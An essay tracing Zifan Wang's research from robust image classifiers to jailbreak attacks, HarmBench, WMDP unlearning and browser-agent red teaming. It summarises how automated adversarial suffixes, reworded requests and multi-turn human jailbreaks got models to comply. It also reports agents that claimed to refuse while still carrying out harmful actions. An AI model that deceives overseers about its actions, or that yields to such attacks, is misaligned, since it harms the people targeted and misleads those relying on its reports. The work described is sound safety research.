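# Zifan Wang: a research career from Carnegie Mellon to the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and Meta

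## Doctoral research at Carnegie Mellon: explaining and hardening image classifiers (to 2023)

Zifan Wang, who also goes by Sail, is a machine-learning researcher who studies how AI systems fail under deliberate attack. He earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2023, then began working on language models, first at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and then at Scale AI, a data and evaluation company. In 2026 he led the adversarial robustness work at Meta Superintelligence Labs.

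Other researchers also publish under the name Zifan Wang. The one described here has the researcher number (ORCID) 0009-0004-6233-2120, and the bibliographic profile *Zifan Wang* lists at least 45 of this researcher's papers from 2020 to 2025.

Wang has a first degree in electrical and information technology from Beijing Institute of Technology, and a master's and a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering from Carnegie Mellon. In the acknowledgements of his thesis, *On the Feature Alignment of Deep Vision Models* (2023), he traces his decision to do research to the first lecture he attended on the university's Silicon Valley campus, where Anupam Datta explained the inner workings of deep neural networks. Datta went on to advise him jointly with Matt Fredrikson, who works on the security, privacy and explainability of machine learning. Wang also thanks Google for providing the computing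 for his work as an intern there.

Wang also co-wrote two papers with links to the company Truera. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), a position paper by Mangal, Leino and colleagues, lists Truera as Datta's affiliation. Wang's own list, *Research Publications*, includes a paper he wrote with Datta, Fredrikson and others on TruLens, a toolkit for inspecting neural networks that came out under Truera's name.

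An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In a well-known case, which Mangal and colleagues reproduce, a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a panda, but labels it "gibbon" after an attacker adds a pattern of noise too faint for a viewer to notice. An attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the model's output. For the panda photograph, that means one score per pixel, and a researcher can plot the scores as a heat map to check whether the classifier relied on the animal or on the background.

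Developers use refusal training to teach a language model to decline harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer such a request anyway, such as the strings of apparent gibberish in a 2023 paper that Wang co-wrote. Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests on which an attack obtains the harmful output, so a lower rate is safer. Researchers who study image classifiers usually report robust accuracy instead, where higher is better because it measures the share of test images that the model still labels correctly under attack.

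### Attributions and decision boundaries

The reasoning behind the thesis's subtitle, "Explainability and Robustness Connected At Hip", is that if noise meaningless to people can change a network's answer, the network must be relying on something in the image that is also meaningless to them. Its attributions, if they are faithful, should therefore look wrong, and training the network to resist the noise should make them look right.

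Wang's 2020 papers dealt mostly with attributions. Score-CAM, with Haofan Wang as first author, belongs to a family of methods that take the activation maps inside an image network, typically from its last convolutional layer, compute their weighted sum and enlarge the result to the size of the picture. Score-CAM derives the weights from scores. Somewhat surprisingly, Wang left this family out of his thesis three years later because he saw no justification for considering it faithful to the network. He did keep a measure from the Score-CAM work, the share of the attribution that falls inside the box around the object.

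"Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution", also from 2020 and with Zifan Wang as first author, studied a different weakness, which is that nearly identical images can receive very different attributions. It proposed measuring this with the attribution's Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much the attribution can change per unit of change in the image. In "Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal", Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) used this measure to explain why robust networks produce sharper heat maps that align more closely with the object, as other researchers had already noticed.

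Their argument starts with the simplest classifier, one that separates apples from bananas with a single flat boundary. One direction, perpendicular to the boundary, accounts for all its decisions. Mathematicians call this direction the normal, and the paper's title puns on the term. The simplest attribution, the saliency map, is the gradient of the model's score with respect to the input, and for this classifier it always lies along the normal.

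Deep networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, are harder to explain. Such a network divides the space of possible images into many regions and acts as a different linear function in each, so its decision boundary is made of flat pieces. The gradient at an image describes only the region that contains the image. When the nearest piece of boundary lies in another region, the gradient may be perpendicular to a plane whose extension there is not part of the real boundary, and the heat map then highlights features that do not decide the label.

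Robustness helps because it steadies the gradient. Let x be the image, x′ the closest point on the boundary, n the normal at that point and g(x) the gradient at x. Suppose the gradient has Lipschitz constant λ in the neighbourhood. The gradient at x′ is n, so moving back to x can change it by at most λ times the distance travelled:

‖n − g(x)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖

Earlier work had linked robust predictions to steady attributions, meaning a small λ, so the saliency map of a robust network should lie close to the true normal. A second result is that, in networks smoothed by averaging over random noise, the mismatch shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the spread of the noise. The proof holds for networks with one layer, and the evidence for deep ones is experimental.

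Using the same geometry, Wang and colleagues proposed two ways to repair attributions for ordinary networks, both based on the nearest boundary. One uses the gradient at x′. The other, Boundary-based Integrated Gradient, averages gradients along the straight line from x′ to x. It modifies an existing method, Integrated Gradients, which starts from a fixed picture instead, usually an all-black one. Finding the exact nearest boundary is computationally intractable, so they approximated it by running several strong attacks and keeping the closest adversarial example.

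They tested the idea on a standard architecture, ResNet50, with 1,500 photographs from ImageNet and 5,000 small images from the ten-class CIFAR-10 collection. On ImageNet, the average distance between the saliency map and the boundary normal was 8.48 for an ordinary network and 0.41 for the most robust-looking of three hardened ones; the other two scored 2.25 and 1.61. The distance between Integrated Gradients and its boundary version fell from 17.07 to 0.69. These drops are large, but they probably overstate how far the directions converge, because the measure depends on length as well as direction. A network with smaller gradients would show a smaller distance even at the same angle.

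A further test used boxes that human annotators had drawn around the objects. On the ordinary network, the positive portion of the attribution within the box was 0.87 for the new method and 0.51 for Integrated Gradients. Other measures differed much less. The share of the total attribution inside the box was 0.54 for the new method, 0.50 for Integrated Gradients and 0.55 for an older method based on random noise. Using only the nearest boundary brought no clear gain on an ordinary network. Across images, closeness to the boundary normal correlated positively with two of the four measures of localisation (0.40 and 0.46 for the saliency map) and barely or negatively with the other two. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the boxes are crude, since some miss relevant objects and others include a lot of background.

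The thesis extended the comparison to more architectures. Wang defined "locality" as the agreement between a network's attributions and the object's bounding box, combining precision and recall into one score. He compared five ordinary networks whose ImageNet accuracy ranged from 58.1% to 81.1%, and their locality scores all stayed near 0.5. Under two of the three attribution methods, these scores were hard to distinguish from those of a network with random weights. Hardened versions of four of the architectures all scored higher than any ordinary network. Under two of the three methods, their scores also rose with robust accuracy, though four networks are limited evidence for a trend.

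Wang concluded from this that if a faithful heat map looks like noise, the fault lies with the network, and researchers should fix the model first. In his view, a technique that produces an attractive heat map for a fragile model deserves suspicion. This conflicts with much of the work on explanation, perhaps including his own boundary method.

Wang did not think robustness was enough. In one demonstration, he gave distorted pictures of an anchor to a hardened network trained only on handwritten digits. The network confidently classified them as 4, 6 and 9, and each answer came with a guarantee of robustness.

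### Networks that certify their own answers

The usual way to harden a classifier is adversarial training, which attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct label for each attacked image. Networks trained this way tend to resist attacks on their training images better than attacks on new ones. In 2023, Wang, Nan Ding and three others published a remedy that penalises sharp curvature of the training loss in the network's top layer. Wang derived the penalty from a theoretical bound on test error and reported that it gave the best robustness yet for vision transformers, then the leading architecture for image accuracy. Robustness of this kind is tested only against known attacks, however, and a stronger attack can defeat it.

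Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that changing an input by less than a stated amount cannot alter the model's prediction. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson built this guarantee into the network in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021). Wang was second author, after Klas Leino, a fellow doctoral student.

No useful classifier can be robust at every point, because some inputs always lie next to a boundary. Their network therefore has one extra output, which stands for "not certified". For each rival to the top-scoring class, K is the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the top score and the rival's score. If ε is the largest input change to guard against, that difference can shrink by at most ε × K. The extra output is the largest value, over all rivals, of the rival's score plus ε × K. If the top score exceeds this output, the prediction is provably robust to changes of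 size up to ε. Otherwise the network abstains.

Suppose the top class scores 5.0, its only serious rival scores 3.2, and K is 2. For ε = 0.5, the extra output is 3.2 + 0.5 × 2 = 4.2, which is below 5.0, so the prediction holds for every change up to that size. For ε = 1, it is 3.2 + 1 × 2 = 5.2, which is above 5.0, so the network returns "not certified". The guarantee ends at ε = 0.9, where ε × K equals the gap of 1.8 between the two scores. For larger ε, the method does not determine whether an adversarial example exists.

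The method depends on K being small. Multiplying the limits of a network's individual layers gives a valid limit for the whole network, but for ordinary networks the product is too large to be useful. On CIFAR-10 it exceeded ten million. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson reduced K through training. Because "not certified" is never the right label for a training image, the standard training procedure penalises the network whenever it fails to certify a correct answer, which pushes K down. In their CIFAR-10 network the limit was 15.8. They also proved that if one network can certify a finite set of points using a separate limit around each point, there is another network that can certify the same points using a single limit for the whole input space, though the proof does not show that training will find it.

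A single limit has the advantage that it can be calculated once, after training, and used for every later input. The table gives Leino and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 for ε = 36/255 (about 0.141). "Certified" means both correct and provably robust.

| Method | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy | Time to certify the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.7% | 0.0% | – |
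| Globally-robust network | 77.0% | 58.4% | 0.4 seconds |
| Local Lipschitz limits (BCP) | 65.7% | 51.3% | 5.8 seconds |
| Dual-network method (KW) | 60.1% | 50.9% | 2,515.6 seconds |
| Randomized smoothing | 74.1% | 64.2% | 36,845.5 seconds |

Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of each image, achieved higher certified accuracy than the new method, but its guarantee is only statistical, with a false-positive rate that researchers usually set around 0.1%. It also took over ten hours, compared with less than half a second for the new method.

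"Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet" (2023), with Kai Hu as first author and Wang as third, extended the work to full-size photographs. Deeper networks normally need shortcut connections that add a block's input to its output, and the usual Lipschitz limit for such a block is loose. The team moved the shortcut inside a single convolution, which keeps the block linear and allows a tight limit. They also replaced a training loss that pushed back only the strongest rival class with one that pushes back every rival at once. With 200 classes, the strongest rival kept changing between passes through the data, so under the old loss one round of training could undo the last.

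The resulting network labelled 45.6% of ImageNet test images correctly and certified 35.0% at ε = 0.141 and 14.2% at ε = 1.0. Wang describes these as the first deterministic guarantees on ImageNet. The standard alternatives did not fit easily into memory at that image size.

### The case for and against certificates

An ε of 0.141 limits the total change across the whole image. Spread evenly over 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, this is less than a tenth of one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale; concentrated in one colour value of one pixel, it is 36 steps. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who rotates the picture or puts a sticker on a road sign.

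Mangal and colleagues took up this objection in October 2023, when Wang had already moved to the Center for AI Safety. He was one of four authors with equal credit. They criticized their own field on the grounds that companies deploy vulnerable models anyway and hardly anyone uses certified ones. The threat model, which specifies who the attacker is, what access they have and what they want, also looks wrong. It excludes changes that real attackers make freely, and it assumes control over every pixel, which real attackers seldom have.

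Their answer is that resisting small changes is a minimum requirement. A security-critical system that fails on invisible noise will not be safe against larger changes. The same mathematics can sometimes cover other changes, such as rotations within a certified range of angles. A guarantee covering every change that preserves an image's meaning would need a formal definition of meaning, and a second network used to judge similarity instead could itself be attacked. Within its limits, a certificate also ends the contest between attackers and defenders. If the true classes are far enough apart, no attacker who stays within ε can push expected accuracy below the certified accuracy, whatever method they invent.

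The other objection is that certified training lowers accuracy. It took CIFAR-10 accuracy from 85.7% to 77.0%, and the 45.6% on ImageNet compares with 81.1% for the best ordinary network in the thesis. Mangal and colleagues reply that robustness does not, in principle, require a loss of accuracy. A well-known argument for a trade-off assumes that images of different classes can be arbitrarily close together, but in standard datasets they are not. When classes are at least 2ε apart, there is a perfectly accurate and robust classifier that a simple Lipschitz check can certify exactly.

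That argument is a sound answer to the claim of impossibility, but it is less helpful to an engineer choosing a model, because the ideal classifier may need far more capacity than present networks have and nobody knows how to train it. Mangal and colleagues concede this. They are optimistic because deterministic certified accuracy on benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 rose by more than 50% within a few years. They also note that attackers can exploit abstention, since inputs designed to fail the check make the system less useful even when they cannot fool it.

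*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes three exploitable flaws in the certifier code of Leino and his co-authors. Two are programming errors, which the team behind the new certifier reported to the developers, and the third comes from rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic. One of the programming errors miscalculates the Lipschitz constant for models with small weights. An attacker who chose a model's starting weights could use this error to get fragile predictions certified as robust, even after the victim had trained the model for robustness, and could then post the model online as safe. The flaws do not affect the mathematical theorem, but users rely on the code. The 2025 certifier comes with a formal proof of its own correctness that rules out all three flaws.

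The most recent certification papers in *Research Publications* date from 2023. The method Wang helped to build could not certify the language models he studied next, because standard attention, the mechanism at their core, has no Lipschitz bound. Mangal and colleagues left designing transformers with such a bound as an open problem.

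## Language-model attacks and safety tests at the Center for AI Safety (2023–2024)

Wang had moved to the Center for AI Safety by 28 July 2023, when his earliest paper on attacking language models appeared with a Center address. The career profile *Zifan Wang* gives his job title as research engineer, and papers from February and March 2024 still list him at the Center.

The Center for AI Safety is a San Francisco nonprofit that does safety research and tries to build up the field. Its stated mission is to reduce "societal-scale risks from AI". Dan Hendrycks, its director, and Oliver Zhang founded it in 2022. In May 2023 it published a short statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, which hundreds of professors and the leaders of major AI companies signed.

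Wang's work at the Center began from the attacker's side.

### An automated attack on refusal training

By mid-2023 people had found many jailbreaks by hand, usually by inventing a scenario that misled the model. Automatic search had been much less successful. An attacker can change an image by tiny amounts and see the classifier's scores shift smoothly, but a language model reads tokens, units of text about the size of a word or smaller, and an attacker can only replace one whole token with another. In June 2023 Nicholas Carlini, Milad Nasr and others reported that automatic search could not reliably defeat refusal training.

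A month later, Zou, Wang and colleagues showed that it could in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Their program finds a string of text that, when added to a harmful request, gets the model to answer. The same string often works for many requests, including some not used in the search. They described the method as a small change to existing ones and were somewhat puzzled that nobody had managed it before.

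The July version has four authors. Andy Zou of Carnegie Mellon is first and Wang second, followed by Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson, who had co-advised Wang's doctorate. Wang's list, *Research Publications*, has six because Carlini and Nasr, who had reported the earlier failure, joined for a later version.

The team first attacked open models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. They used 25 harmful requests to find one string, then tested it on 100 new requests. It worked on 98% of them with Vicuna-7B, a small chat model, and on 84% with Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. The best earlier method did equally well on Vicuna but reached only 35% on Llama.

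More surprisingly, strings found on small open models also worked on commercial ones, which the team could query but not inspect. The table gives attack success rates over 388 harmful requests. The middle column is for a single string found on Vicuna and Guanaco, another family of open models. In the last column, an attack counts as successful if any of several strings worked.

| Model | Request alone | With one string | With any of several strings |
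|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column is a generous count, and for PaLM 2 the team also checked eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. But a real attacker can also try several times, so this is probably the more relevant figure. It is harder to tell how much the result depends on the models being related. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, and in image research, attacks transfer especially well between a model and others trained to imitate it. Zou and colleagues raised this as a possible reason for the high rates on GPT-3.5, but it would not explain the results for PaLM 2 or Claude 1.

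The paper continued the subject of Wang's doctoral work. It cites the globally-robust networks he had built with Leino and Fredrikson among the defences that practitioners "almost never" use, and it lists slowness as a drawback alongside the familiar problems with accuracy and narrow threat models. Zou and colleagues left open whether attackers or defenders would prevail with language models. But they took the history of image classifiers, which attacks still defeat, as a reason to consider alternatives to repairing a model after it has learned to produce harmful material.

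The threat model is easier to define for attacks on a language model's refusals than for attacks on image models, because researchers don't have to define which changes preserve the input's meaning. A model should refuse a request for harmful help however it is worded, so any change to the text is a valid test.

The team sent preliminary results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, and expected their printed examples to stop working soon. They released their code but did not print complete attack strings. They argued that publishing added little harm for the time being, because any determined group could have found the technique and hand-made jailbreaks were already circulating widely. They thought the risk would grow once language models began to act autonomously. *The New York Times* and *The Register* covered the attack.

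Zou and colleagues argued that their gibberish strings would not be easy to filter out. They said that detectors had all failed against image attacks, because an attacker can search for an input that fools the detector and the model together. This was an argument by analogy, with little evidence from language models at the time. They also noted that some of their strings contained readable phrases.

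Later work mostly supports it. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which Wang also co-wrote, compared attacks and described filtering as the most widely used defence in commercial systems. It recommended combining filtering with defences inside the model, because a jailbroken model can help its user get past an output filter, for example by writing the answer in code. Two of the attacks it compared, PAIR and TAP, use a second language model to compose the prompt. The resulting prompt reads like ordinary prose, so a filter for gibberish doesn't catch it. The objection is therefore reasonable against the original strings, but not against automated attacks in general.

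*Research Publications* also lists two smaller papers from November 2023, one on whether language models can follow simple rules and one on attacks that carry over between models doing coding tasks.

### Reading and steering a model's internal activity

Zou also led a project that looked inside the model for weaknesses and remedies. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) proposed studying a network through its overall patterns of activity. Wang was 14th of 21 authors, and Hendrycks was last.

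At each layer, a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called its representation. Many researchers try to explain a network from the bottom up, through single neurons and the small circuits that connect them. Zou and colleagues worked from the top down, studying the whole representation to find where in it a concept such as honesty appears. They also saw little value in saliency maps, the heat maps Wang studied in his doctorate, because a map of the input gives limited insight into what happens inside the network.

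To find honesty with their method, a researcher gives the model the same statement twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest, and subtracts one representation at a chosen layer from the other. Each difference also reflects the particular statement, so the researcher repeats this with many statements to find what the differences have in common. The researcher does this with principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique that finds the direction along which the differences vary most. This direction is the vector v.

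For a concept such as utility, the prompts instead contain scenarios with different amounts of it and a question about the amount. Neither procedure requires human-labeled examples, which removes one source of human bias.

Reading and steering both follow from v. If h is the model's representation at some token, then

score = h · v

measures how far h points along v, and a researcher can use that score as a monitor for lying. To steer the model, the researcher changes the representation while the model is running:

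h′ = h + αv

The number α sets how hard to push, and a negative value pushes the other way. For example, with two numbers instead of thousands, let v be (0.6, 0.8) and h be (1, −2). The score is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, which is on the dishonest side. Adding 3v changes h to (2.8, 0.4) and raises the score to 2.

The best-known result is on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. By increasing honesty in this way, with no labelled answers, the team raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points over the model's usual performance, more than any earlier method had achieved. The model therefore evidently had the information to answer some questions correctly but gave the popular answer anyway. However, steering cannot supply a fact that the model never learned, and a test built on misconceptions suits the method unusually well.

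Two prompts that differ in honesty may also differ in tone or wording, and v will include any difference that is consistent. A high score alone does not show that the model uses that direction for anything. Steering is a better test because it intervenes on the model, but later researchers found its effects uneven. The same vector can move some inputs the intended way and others the opposite way, and a strong push can damage the model's general performance. The approach has lasted despite these problems, and the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) still divides the field into the same two steps, reading and control.

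### HarmBench

The July 2023 attack paper included its own set of harmful requests, as did most rival papers. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine ways of testing attacks in earlier work, with so little overlap that nobody could rank the attacks. They created HarmBench to try to provide a standard test. Mazeika was first author, Wang was fifth of 12 and Hendrycks was last.

Papers differed in how many tokens a model could write before its answer was judged. This detail was easy to overlook, but Mazeika and colleagues found that it alone could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. They fixed the limit at 512 tokens. They also fixed the judge, using a version of the open model Llama 2 13B that they trained for the purpose, because a company can change or withdraw a commercial model without notice. Many earlier judges had failed on simple cases, such as an answer that opens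 with a refusal and then complies.

An answer counts as a success for the attacker if the model clearly tries to do what the request asks, even if the result is poor, such as malware that doesn't work. Otherwise, a model would look safe just because it was incompetent.

HarmBench has 510 harmful requests, 110 of which include an image. Developers may tune their methods on 100 requests and must keep the other 410 for the final test. Of the 510, Mazeika and colleagues call 100 contextual because they come with specific material for the model to work on, such as a profile of a voter who is to be sent a misleading email. These are meant to test for harmful help that a search engine could not already provide. In a small check, one team member searched Google for answers to 20 requests from each of three collections. The searches answered 55% and 50% of the requests from two older collections,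 but none of HarmBench's contextual ones. Models were also considerably more likely to comply with the contextual requests than with the plain ones.

The team ran 18 attack methods against 33 models, 24 of them open. Every attack had a low success rate on at least one model, and every model did poorly against at least one attack. A model's resistance to a single attack is therefore little evidence that it will resist others.

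The other main finding was that size had no link to robustness within six families of models, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. This contradicted earlier work, which had suggested that larger models are harder to attack. Mazeika and colleagues found large differences between families, which suggests that training matters more than size. Requests for copyrighted text were an exception. The largest models complied with them more often, probably because the smaller ones could not recite the text.

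Mazeika and colleagues also tried adversarial training, the standard defence for image classifiers, on a language model. Their method, R2D2, keeps a pool of attack prompts, updates them against the model during training, and trains the model to refuse them. The attack from the July 2023 paper succeeded against the resulting 7-billion-parameter model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. But the R2D2 model scored somewhat lower for conversation than a comparable model, 6.0 against 6.5. The improvement was also smaller for attacks unlike the one used in training, including PAIR and TAP. Adversarial training has much the same limit with images.

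HarmBench remains a reference point. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) credits it with bringing consistency to a fragmented field and considers it especially useful for repeated rounds of safety training because it links attacks and defences.

### WMDP and the removal of hazardous knowledge

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in a model, and a jailbreak can still extract it. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge so that even a successful jailbreak can't retrieve it. To measure progress, researchers needed a public test of hazardous knowledge that would not spread it.

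*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) takes its initials from "Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy". Nathaniel Li of the Center and Alexander Pan of Berkeley were joint first authors, Wang was 30th of 57 authors, and Hendrycks was last. Several of the others worked at Scale AI, where Wang later worked.

The benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. Its questions serve as proxies for dangerous knowledge by testing knowledge that precedes it, is closely related to it or forms part of it. For example, research on making pathogens more transmissible is a precursor to developing new viruses, so a model that has lost its knowledge of that research should also have lost much of its knowledge of how to develop new viruses. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the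 team removed any that specialists considered sensitive.

A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. Li and colleagues did not claim that a high score means a model could help one, because a model can know the separate facts and still be unable to combine them into a working plan.

The same paper introduced an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which borrows its central idea from representation engineering. RMU continues a model's training with a loss, a quantity that training tries to make small, in two parts:

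loss = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over hazardous text + α × average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over ordinary text

Here h(t) is the updated model's representation of a token t at one chosen layer, and h₀(t) is the original model's. The vector u has a fixed random direction, and c is a large number. The first part, the forget loss, pushes the representation of every hazardous token towards the same large, meaningless vector, which later layers cannot easily process. The second part, the retain loss, penalizes changes to the representation of ordinary text. The weight α balances the two.

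The team used biology papers and GitHub documents on computer security as hazardous text, and Wikipedia articles as ordinary text. They never trained on the test questions, because they wanted to remove a whole field of knowledge by training on a limited sample of it. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

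The table shows scores before and after RMU. Random guessing would score 25% on the first three measures. MMLU tests broad academic knowledge, and MT-Bench rates conversation.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
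| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

On Zephyr, the strongest earlier method for biology lowered that score only to 43.8%, and it cut MMLU to 51.2%. Although the MMLU averages in the table don't show it, RMU sharply reduced scores on introductory virology and computer security, subjects that students and defenders need as much as attackers do. Li and colleagues suggested that a company could offer the unlearned model to the public and keep the full one for approved users such as virologists and security staff.

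They also checked whether the knowledge was gone. Simple classifiers trained on the unlearned model's internal activity recovered the right answers only slightly more often than chance. The automated attack from 2023 extracted the answers from the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, but produced only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours of computing. That test used only two questions, too few to measure how well the unlearned model resists the attack. Li and colleagues suspected that RMU, which alters only three layers, might obscure knowledge more than erase it. Other researchers have since recovered much of what unlearning methods appeared to remove, sometimes with only a little further training, which also suggests that the knowledge was suppressed.

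*TIME* covered the WMDP benchmark and RMU, and researchers still use both. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* used WMDP to test unlearning and compared newer methods with RMU as a baseline.

Leading models now get most of the biology questions right. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) gives scores between 88.4% and 90.4% for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two of Meta's own models. The best unmodified open model of 2024 in the table scored 75.3%. Because the leading models are only two points apart, the questions are no longer much use for ranking them, but they can still be used to test whether an unlearning method has worked.

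## Agents, human red teaming and a published position at Scale AI (2024–2025)

Between the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, Wang worked at Tiny Fish. The career profile *Zifan Wang* lists him as a founding machine-learning engineer who built infrastructure for developing AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a web browser. The profile gives no dates, but he probably held the job in the spring or summer of 2024, between his last papers at the Center and an August paper from Scale AI.

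Wang joined SEAL, Scale AI's safety and evaluation research lab, as a research scientist for agents and safety. The profile also gives him the title Head of SEAL. It is the only source for that title, since his papers from the period give his employer but not his rank. He moved to Meta in September 2025.

### Human testers against four defences

By mid-2024 several new defences seemed close to stopping jailbreaks. Their developers reported attack success rates near zero on tests such as HarmBench. Those tests used automated attacks that had to succeed with a single message, but chatbot users can send more than one.

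Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced human red teamers attack defended language models in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. Wang was seventh of nine authors. The testers used an ordinary chat window, without access to the model's internals, to try to get harmful answers to 240 requests from HarmBench. Each tester had 30 minutes per request, and up to three could try the same one, each starting from scratch. A jailbreak counted as successful only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both judged the answer harmful.

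All four defences protected the same small open model, Llama 3 8B. RR and CYGNET disrupt the internal representations that lead to harmful answers, an idea related to representation engineering. LAT applies adversarial training to the model's internal activity. DERTA trains the model to stop partway through a harmful answer and refuse. The table gives attack success rates.

| Defence | Best single automated attack | Any automated attack | Human testers |
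|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.4% |

The automated figures for CYGNET come from its developers, who may have used different settings. On the other three defences, people succeeded between 19.6 and 65.4 percentage points more often than six automated attacks combined. CYGNET had appeared stronger than RR under automated attack, but people broke it more often than RR.

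Li and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison between people and automated attacks. The people could send several messages, and 91.6% of their successes took more than one, so the study can't separate the effect of longer conversations from that of human ingenuity. People also cost far more than automated attacks. Scale AI sells red teaming to AI developers and had a commercial interest in the result. Still, the time limit probably makes the human success rates too low, since a real attacker usually wants only a few answers and can spend longer on them. The team also tested the models without the filters a company might add, so the rates don't describe a finished product.

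The testers then attacked RMU, the unlearning method from the WMDP paper. They had no technical training in biosecurity and spent 240 hours on 43 questions. Their success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined, so RMU had left at least some of the knowledge in the model. This test is better evidence than the two-question check in the original paper.

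### The same model as chatbot and as browser agent

Developers have mostly done refusal training in chat. In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested whether it still works when the same model operates a web browser. Priyanshu Kumar did the work as an intern at Scale AI. Wang was last author and handled correspondence, and his former adviser Matt Fredrikson was a co-author. The first version, from October 2024, was titled "Refusal-trained LLMs are easily jailbroken as browser agents".

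Their test set, BrowserART, has 100 harmful tasks. In 47 of them, the agent has to write something harmful and send or post it. In the other 53, the agent has to do something harmful on a website, such as repeatedly trying to log in to someone else's account. The team adapted 54 tasks from HarmBench and another collection and wrote the remaining 46. They built imitation websites for 77 tasks so that nothing would reach the public. The other 23 needed the real internet, and the researchers watched those runs in case they had to step in.

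Every task also has a chat version. In one chat version, the user asks for an email that would persuade someone to reveal their social security number. In the browser version of the same task, the user supplies an address and the agent writes to it.

Without any jailbreak, GPT-4o attempted 12% of the tasks as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent. The table shows how often agents built on eight models attempted the tasks. For the middle column, team members reworded the requests that the agent refused. The last column counts a task as attempted if the plain request or any of four attacks worked.

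| Model behind the agent | Plain request | Reworded by people | Any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25% | 65% | 74% |
| o1-mini | 24% | 84% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% | 70% | 75% |
| o1-preview | 13% | 63% | 66% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 11% | 40% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10% | 73% | 75% |

GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were extreme cases. The other six agents attempted a quarter of the tasks or fewer when the requests were plain, and the refusals of Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 weakened least. But rewording the requests raised the share of tasks attempted to at least 40% for every agent. As in HarmBench, these figures count attempts, whether or not they succeeded. GPT-4o judged most cases, and it sometimes counted an attempt where there was none or missed a real one.

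Kumar and colleagues checked two possible causes. An agent reads much more text than a chatbot, so they put a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens in front of each chat request. Only Gemini became noticeably more compliant. They also gave the models dummy tools and the browser wording of each task without a working browser agent, and the models still refused about as often as in chat. Their best guess was that developers had not included agent tasks in refusal training, but they couldn't check this against the companies' training data.

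In the logs, some agents wrote that they could not help with a request and then carried on with it. A safety test that checks only for refusal wording would count those runs as safe.

### The gap in 2026

Research from 2026 still finds the mismatch between words and actions that Kumar's team had noticed in its logs, including in some leading models. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all six sometimes refused in words while making a forbidden tool call. Even when the instructions told the models to check that each action was authorised, 219 such cases remained. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that a browser agent built on GPT-5.1 often carried out a harmful action before writing its refusal. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most robust model in DTap's browser tests.

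In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), basic agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused none of the harmful tasks. They refused over 90% when given a step for reasoning about safety and an explicit option to refuse. The first result probably exaggerates the problem, because the basic agents lacked that option. But the improvement suggests that the models could recognise the harm, and that the way developers build agents is partly at fault.

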